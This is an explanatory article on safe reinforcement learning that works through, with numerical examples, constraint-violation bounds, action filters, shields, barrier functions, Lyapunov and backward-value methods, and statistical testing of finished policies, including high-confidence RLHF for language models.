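$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\ \ \text{if the cost may exceed the limit by }\varepsilon,\qquad \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \ \text{if it may not}$$

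In both cases the policy's reward is within ε of the best. ζ is the largest margin by which any policy stays within the limit. For 20 states, 5 actions, 5 steps, ε = 0.1 and ζ = 1, the formulas give 1.25 million episodes if the limit may be slightly exceeded and 31 million if it is strict. The smaller number matches the known minimum for learning with no constraint, so a limit that may be slightly exceeded makes learning essentially no harder. A strict limit multiplies the number by H²/ζ², which becomes very large if even the safest policy is close to the limit.

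To meet the strict limit, the algorithm uses a lower one during learning, as FlexDOME does. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, used the same idea to obtain a compliant policy from a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². But they assumed a *generative model*, which lets the learner try any action in any state on request. The newer result requires only ordinary episodes from a starting state. Its bound on violations during learning lets episodes below the limit cancel out those above it, so it doesn't guarantee that the policies used along the way are safe.

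### From tables to neural networks

Almost none of these theorems apply to the robot on the floor with hazards. They require the learner to count visits to every state and action, but the robot's sensor readings are continuous, so it may never see the same state twice. Rounding the readings doesn't solve this, because ten sensors with ten levels each already have ten billion combinations, and the bounds grow with the number of states. Describing states by a limited set of features partly solves the problem. Liu and colleagues (2021) cite a method whose √K bounds depend on the number of features instead of the number of states, but these bounds are on the cancelling sums and hold only if the features describe the problem linearly.

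Needing a safe starting policy is probably a smaller obstacle. A simulated hopper can stay under its speed limit by moving slowly, and a robot that starts outside the hazards can often stop. Knowing the policy's exact expected cost is harder, although the user could estimate it by running the policy many times. Liu and colleagues show that their pessimistic algorithm doesn't require the user to know the exact value.

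Neural networks also have no reliable equivalent of the confidence interval. The proofs depend on knowing how wrong an estimate might be, but cost critics tend to underestimate costs by an unknown amount. The guarantee is lost if the margin is too small for the critic's error, yet a margin large enough to cover any conceivable error would rule out every useful policy.

The algorithms are easier to extend to neural networks than the proofs are. Lu and colleagues combined their augmented Lagrangian with PPO and another policy-gradient method, and it performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. This shows that a method with a last-iterate theorem for simple policies can also train neural networks, but not that the theorem's guarantee still holds for them.

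## What do action filters and tests before deployment guarantee?

The theorems about whole runs of learning mostly apply to small tables of states, not to neural networks. An *action filter* is a separate program that works without changing the network. It checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any that could lead to a violation. With a correct model of the task and a safe policy to fall back on, a filter can keep every episode within the limit, even during training. A statistical test of the finished policy needs no model, but it can only show that violations are rare.

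### Could a backup policy still finish within the limit?

Many filters rely on a *backup policy*, a simple controller whose cost the designer can predict. Among hazards, it might leave any hazard by the shortest way and then stop. Let b be the budget left in the episode and K(s) the most that the backup policy could still cost from state s. The filter allows a proposed action a only if

$$c(s,a)+K(s')\le b\quad\text{for every state } s' \text{ that could follow}$$

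Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

Suppose the robot has 5 units of budget left and the policy proposes entering a hazard. Entering costs 1 unit, and the backup policy might need 6 more steps to get out, each costing 1 unit. The total could reach 7, so the filter blocks the action. With 10 units left, the filter would allow the action.

If the backup policy can complete the whole episode within the limit, the filter keeps every episode within it. An action that passes leaves enough budget for the backup policy to finish the episode from the next state. If an action fails, the backup policy takes over, and K(s) already covers the cost of anything it might do. The budget therefore never falls below zero, even if the learning policy acts at random. In the two-route example, where the limit is 4, the backup policy takes route B. The filter replaces route A with route B every time,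 so every episode has a cost of 3.

The guarantee depends on K. If K is too low, the filter can let the robot enter a state where it blocks every action. Running the backup policy anyway may limit the damage, but the guarantee no longer holds. If K is too high, the filter blocks useful actions. And if the robot could skid into a hazard at any step, the worst-case cost is so high that no backup policy qualifies, even at the start. Many methods therefore replace the worst case with an expected cost or a probability, which gives weaker guarantees.

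Jeong and colleagues' mobile network used a simple filter to block actions that would exceed the remaining budget. Such a filter is easy to build when each action uses a known amount of the budget and an action that uses none is always available.

### Shields and barrier functions

A *shield* does the calculation in advance, using a formal model of the possible transitions. One way to build it is to mark all forbidden states, then keep marking states where every available action could lead to a marked state, until there are no more to mark. Every unmarked state then has at least one action that certainly leads to an unmarked state, and the shield allows only such actions. To enforce an episode limit, the states have to include the remaining budget. If the model omits a transition that can happen, the robot can end up in a marked state, where no action is guaranteed to be safe.

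In a related design called Simplex, a monitor switches from an unverified controller to a certified backup when it predicts a loss of safety, as Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) explain in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*.

*Control barrier functions* suit continuous motion, where nobody can list all the states. The designer chooses a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary. The filter then requires

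$$h(s_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t),\qquad 0<\alpha\le 1$$

With α = 0.2, if a robot is at h = 10, h can fall by at most 2 in the next step. If it falls to 8, it can then fall by at most 1.6, and so on, so h never becomes negative. The backup-policy check is the special case with h = b − K(s) and α = 1.

The hard part is finding an h for which a permitted action always exists. The distance to a wall doesn't meet this condition. A robot moving at 10 metres per second that can slow down by 10 metres per second every second needs 5 metres to stop, so if it is 4 metres from the wall, it will crash whatever the filter does. If h is instead the distance minus the braking distance, it equals −1 in that position, so the filter would have made the robot brake earlier. But if the floor is wet and the brakes work half as well, the robot needs 10 metres to stop, and a filter using this h would brake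 too late.

### A safety layer learned from data

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, built a filter whose model comes from recorded experience. It limits a measured quantity x, such as a temperature, at every step. A network estimates how sensitive x is to each part of the action, which gives a prediction one step ahead:

$$x(s')\approx x(s)+g(s)^\top a$$

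If the prediction exceeds the limit m, the *safety layer* makes the smallest change to the action that brings it back:

$$a^*=a-\lambda\,g(s),\qquad \lambda=\left[\frac{x(s)+g(s)^\top a-m}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right]_+$$

For example, let x = 0.8, m = 0.9 and g = (0.2, 0.1). The predicted result of the action (1, 1) is 1.1, so λ = 4 and the layer changes the action to (0.2, 0.6), whose predicted result is exactly 0.9.

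The formula assumes that a suitable action exists and that at most one limit matters at a time. The layer checks only one step ahead and has no backup policy, so momentum can carry a robot past the limit. Dalal and colleagues therefore made the layer intervene early by giving it tighter limits. In one task, a ball had to stay between 0 and 1, and the layer used limits of 0.1 and 0.9.

They tested the layer on two ball tasks and two spaceship tasks, with ten seeds each, and recorded no violations. When they instead penalised the agent for getting close to a wall, many violations remained. They counted violations only in the evaluation episodes, which they ran after each training episode, so the count leaves out the training episodes themselves. It also leaves out the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task that supplied the model's training data, some of which could end in a violation. They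 suggest that in a real plant such data could come from existing logs, with a conservative controller taking over near the limits.

A more accurate model didn't always make a better filter. When Dalal and colleagues collected data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, instead of choosing a new one at every step, the model predicted more accurately but the filter worked less well.

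The layer limits each state separately, so it doesn't limit an episode's total cost.

### Comparing an action with the backup

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, developed a filter called SAILR for tasks where the robot must avoid certain unsafe states. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated probability of reaching an unsafe state if the robot takes action a and the backup policy π_b then takes over. The filter replaces the action if

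$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,\pi_b)>\eta$$

With η = 0.01, the filter replaces an action whose risk is 5% if the backup policy's risk is 1%. If the risks are 80.5% and 80%, it allows the action, because the backup policy is hardly any safer. A filter with a fixed cap on risk would block both actions, although blocking the second would barely reduce the risk.

Wagener and colleagues prove that, with the filter running, the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most

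$$Q(s_0,\pi_b)+\frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

The probability is discounted, and σ allows for underestimates of risk. At γ = 0.99, the division multiplies σ and η by 100. If the backup policy has a risk of 1%, a threshold of η = 0.001 raises the bound to 11%, and an error of 0.001 in the estimates can add another 20 percentage points. The bound limits how often episodes become unsafe, but a single episode can still become unsafe.

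SAILR also trains the policy to work without the filter. When the filter intervenes, the learning algorithm treats the episode as over and records a reward of −1. Ordinary PPO can then train the policy, with no Lagrange multiplier. If the trained policy is nearly optimal for this altered task, its risk without the filter is nearly as low as with it. But the policy can't learn any behaviour that the filter blocks, even if that behaviour would earn a high reward.

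In one test, a simulated half-cheetah had to run while keeping part of its body within a range of heights. SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO, and its final reward was comparable to CPO's. In another test, a simpler robot had to circle inside a boundary. SAILR was safer than both other methods there and earned more reward, even with a deliberately biased model.

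One of the half-cheetah filters only predicted the body's height after the next step. It prevented every violation in training, but the policy was consistently unsafe without the filter. Wagener and colleagues think the filter probably rejected every available action in some states, so the policy had no acceptable action to learn there. Zero violations with a filter running therefore don't show that the policy is safe without it.

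### Lyapunov functions

The same idea can turn an average limit on the whole episode into a condition on each state. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, do this with a *Lyapunov function*, a tool that control engineers use to prove stability. Here, the function L gives every state an allowance for future cost. It has to satisfy two conditions:

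$$L(s_0)\le d,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[c(s)+\gamma L(s')\big]\le L(s)\ \text{ in every state } s$$

Each allowance is at least the current cost plus the average discounted allowance at the next step. Applying the second condition step by step shows that the expected discounted cost of the episode is at most L(s₀), and so at most d.

To construct L, the method needs a baseline policy that already complies. If its expected cost is J_B, the practical version lets each action raise the baseline's expected future cost by at most

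$$(1-\gamma)(d-J_B)$$

With a limit of 25, a baseline cost of 15 and γ = 0.99, the allowed increase is 0.1 per step. The discounted sum of these increases is at most 10, which is the gap between the baseline cost and the limit. A safety layer like the one above can enforce this condition, and the improved policy becomes the next baseline. If the condition has to hold only on average over visited states, rather than at each state, it becomes the same constraint as in CPO.

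If the estimates were exact, every policy during training would keep its average cost within the limit. In simulated tasks, the method of Chow and colleagues quickly brought the cost below the limit, while a Lagrangian method hovered around it. But in a robot navigation task with a limit on collision energy, every method they tried, including their own, ended above the limit. They attribute this to approximation errors and randomness, and say the limit was also too strict. They then ran one of the policies on a real robot, which travelled 500 metres around an office and avoided furniture and people. It wobbled in a way it hadn't in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped.

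### Backward value functions

Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, add to the usual cost critic a second one that estimates the expected cost *so far*, given only the current state. They require in every state that

$$V_{\text{back}}(s)+V_C(s)-c(s)\le d$$

where the last term avoids counting the present cost twice.

The backward critic's estimate resembles Sauté's remaining budget, but it averages over all the ways of reaching a state. If half of the robots at a doorway have accumulated a cost of 0 and the other half 24, the estimate is 12 for all of them. If the expected future cost is 10 and the doorway itself adds none, the estimated total is 22, which is within a limit of 25. But the robots already at 24 will end at about 34. The method therefore limits only the average cost, whereas a filter that tracks each robot's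 actual total could stop those robots.

Satija and colleagues prove that if one policy complies, so does the next, provided the update is small enough. For an episode of T steps, the probability that an update shifts between actions in any state can be at most

$$\frac{d-J_C}{2\,c_{\max}T^2}$$

With 1,000 steps, a largest cost of 1 per step and a spare budget of 10, this is 0.000005. A policy exactly at the limit can't change at all. The theory also assumes that every policy can eventually get from any state to any other.

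The proof didn't cover the experiments, because they started from random policies, which may not comply with the limit. The cost exceeded the limit early in training on some tasks, and Satija and colleagues say that complete safety is impossible without some prior knowledge. Later in training, their method mostly stayed within the limit, and did so better than the Lyapunov method. On a circling task with PPO, however, some runs got stuck in states from which the agent couldn't get back within the limit.

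### A guarantee of reaching the goal

CALF-Wrapper, which Malaniya and colleagues published in November 2026, has a proven guarantee about reaching a goal, but not about limiting cost. It relies on a fallback controller that is known to reach a goal region and stay there. The wrapper switches to a trained policy whenever that policy's critic rises by a set amount above a stored value, and then updates the stored value. It also uses the trained policy at random, with a probability that shrinks over time. If the critic has an upper bound, it can rise by the set amount only a limited number of times. The fallback controller therefore eventually takes over for good, and the wrapper reaches the goal as reliably as the fallback does.

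Malaniya and colleagues say that the wrapper doesn't detect or prevent constraint violations. A robot could drive through every hazard on its way to the goal and still satisfy the theorem.

The main theorem also gives no time limit. In the pendulum task, the critic's required rise was 0.0155. If the critic started at −300 and its upper bound was 0, it could rise by that amount more than 19,000 times, but an episode has only 200 steps. A second theorem gives bounds for finite times, but the experiments don't evaluate them.

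The comparison with PPO-Lagrangian used failure to reach the goal as the cost. The table shows the share of 100 trials that ended in the goal region, then the average reward, for policies whose rewards were in the middle and at the top of the range seen in training.

| Controller | Pendulum, middle | Pendulum, top | Cart and pole, middle | Cart and pole, top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 100%, −373 | 100%, −373 | 100%, −763 | 100%, −763 |
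| Trained policy alone | 0%, −703 | 77%, −341 | 90%, −884 | 92%, −625 |
| Wrapper, cautious setting | 100%, −258 | 100%, −203 | 100%, −464 | 100%, −481 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 70%, −360 | 100%, −274 | 96%, −874 | 100%, −557 |

The wrapper did better than PPO-Lagrangian in all four columns, but it had a working controller to fall back on and PPO-Lagrangian didn't. Settings that relied more on the trained policy were less dependable. The most permissive one reached the goal in 3% of trials with the middle pendulum policy and 84% with the top one. The wrapper acts only after training, so these results don't measure violations during learning.

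### Testing a finished policy on fresh data

The *Seldonian* scheme tests a policy after training and before anyone uses it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*.

1. The program splits its data into two parts.
2. It trains a candidate policy on the first part.
3. It uses the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound on the quantity that has a limit, such as the average cost.
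4. It returns the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found", and the user can keep the old policy.

The second part has to be data that was not used in training, because training favours policies that look safe on the training data, and some of them look safe only by luck.

At a 95% confidence level, the scheme returns a policy that exceeds the cost limit in at most 5% of attempts. More than 5% of the policies it returns can still be unsafe, because some attempts return no policy. For example, if the training method produces only unsafe candidates, at most 5% of attempts return a policy, but all of the returned policies are unsafe.

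### 299 episodes without a violation

The same scheme can test how often single episodes exceed the limit. If a policy violates the limit in a share p of episodes, the probability of n independent episodes without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, a clean result must have a probability of at most 5% when p is 1%:

$$0.99^{\,n}\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.07$$

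So 298 episodes just miss the target, with a probability of 5.004%, and 299 are enough.

| Violation rate to rule out | Episodes needed, all without a violation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the tester plans to accept one violation, the 1% test needs 473 episodes instead of 299.

Policies that meet the 1% requirement can also fail the test. A policy that violates the limit in 0.5% of episodes has only a 22% chance of completing 299 episodes without a violation, and one that violates it in 0.1% of episodes has a 74% chance. More of these policies would pass a larger test that allows a few violations.

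The calculation doesn't require a model or any assumption about the shape of the cost distribution. But like any chance constraint, it doesn't account for how far an episode exceeds the limit, and it can never show that the violation rate is zero.

### Repeated tests and changed conditions

The 5% error rate applies to one test of one policy, chosen before anyone sees the results. If a team tests ten policies that each violate the limit in 1% of episodes, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, even if each is tested on fresh episodes. Dividing the permitted error rate by ten corrects this, but each policy then needs 528 clean episodes. Restarting the test after every violation is worse, because any policy that sometimes complies will eventually complete 299 clean episodes in a row.

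If the team adjusts the training in response to test failures and then tests again on the same layouts, those layouts have become part of the training data. Any update after the test also produces a new policy that the result doesn't cover.

The bound also assumes that the test episodes come from the same conditions as later use. Suppose a robot passes the test on dry floors, but a tenth of its later runs are on wet floors, where it exceeds the limit 20% of the time. Violations on wet floors alone make its overall violation rate at least 2%, twice the rate the test ruled out. More test episodes on dry floors would not reveal this.

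### High-confidence RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues applied the Seldonian scheme to language models. Like Safe RLHF, their method limits the average harm of responses, as scored by a learned cost model. The final test requires

$$\bar C+\frac{S}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta}\ \le\ \tau$$

The left side is the average cost of m held-out responses plus a margin for sampling error, where S is the standard deviation of those costs and t comes from Student's t-distribution. With S = 10 and δ = 0.1, the margin is about 0.2 for 4,000 responses and 1.3 for 100. Training uses a similar formula with a larger margin, which makes the candidate more likely to pass.

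The proof assumes that the average cost is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples. Using Hoeffding's inequality instead avoids this assumption if costs have known bounds.

To check the guarantee, they trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, thirty times with δ = 0.1 and a limit of zero. All thirty candidates passed, and a large separate dataset confirmed that all were within the limit. By the calculation above, thirty successes out of thirty put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the promised 10%. But the trials used resampled training data, so they weren't fully independent. Because no candidate failed, the trials also don't measure how well the test rejects unsafe models.

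Tests with a larger model, Llama3.2-3B, used five limits from 0 to −12. The new method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single training run. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated the new method's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%. It rated the new method's response more helpful in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%.

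As with Safe RLHF, the limit applies only to the average score and doesn't cover harm that the cost model misses. Applying the 299-episode test to individual responses would solve the first problem but not the second. Chittepu and colleagues also warn that the guarantee can weaken as prompts change after deployment, for instance when users rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.
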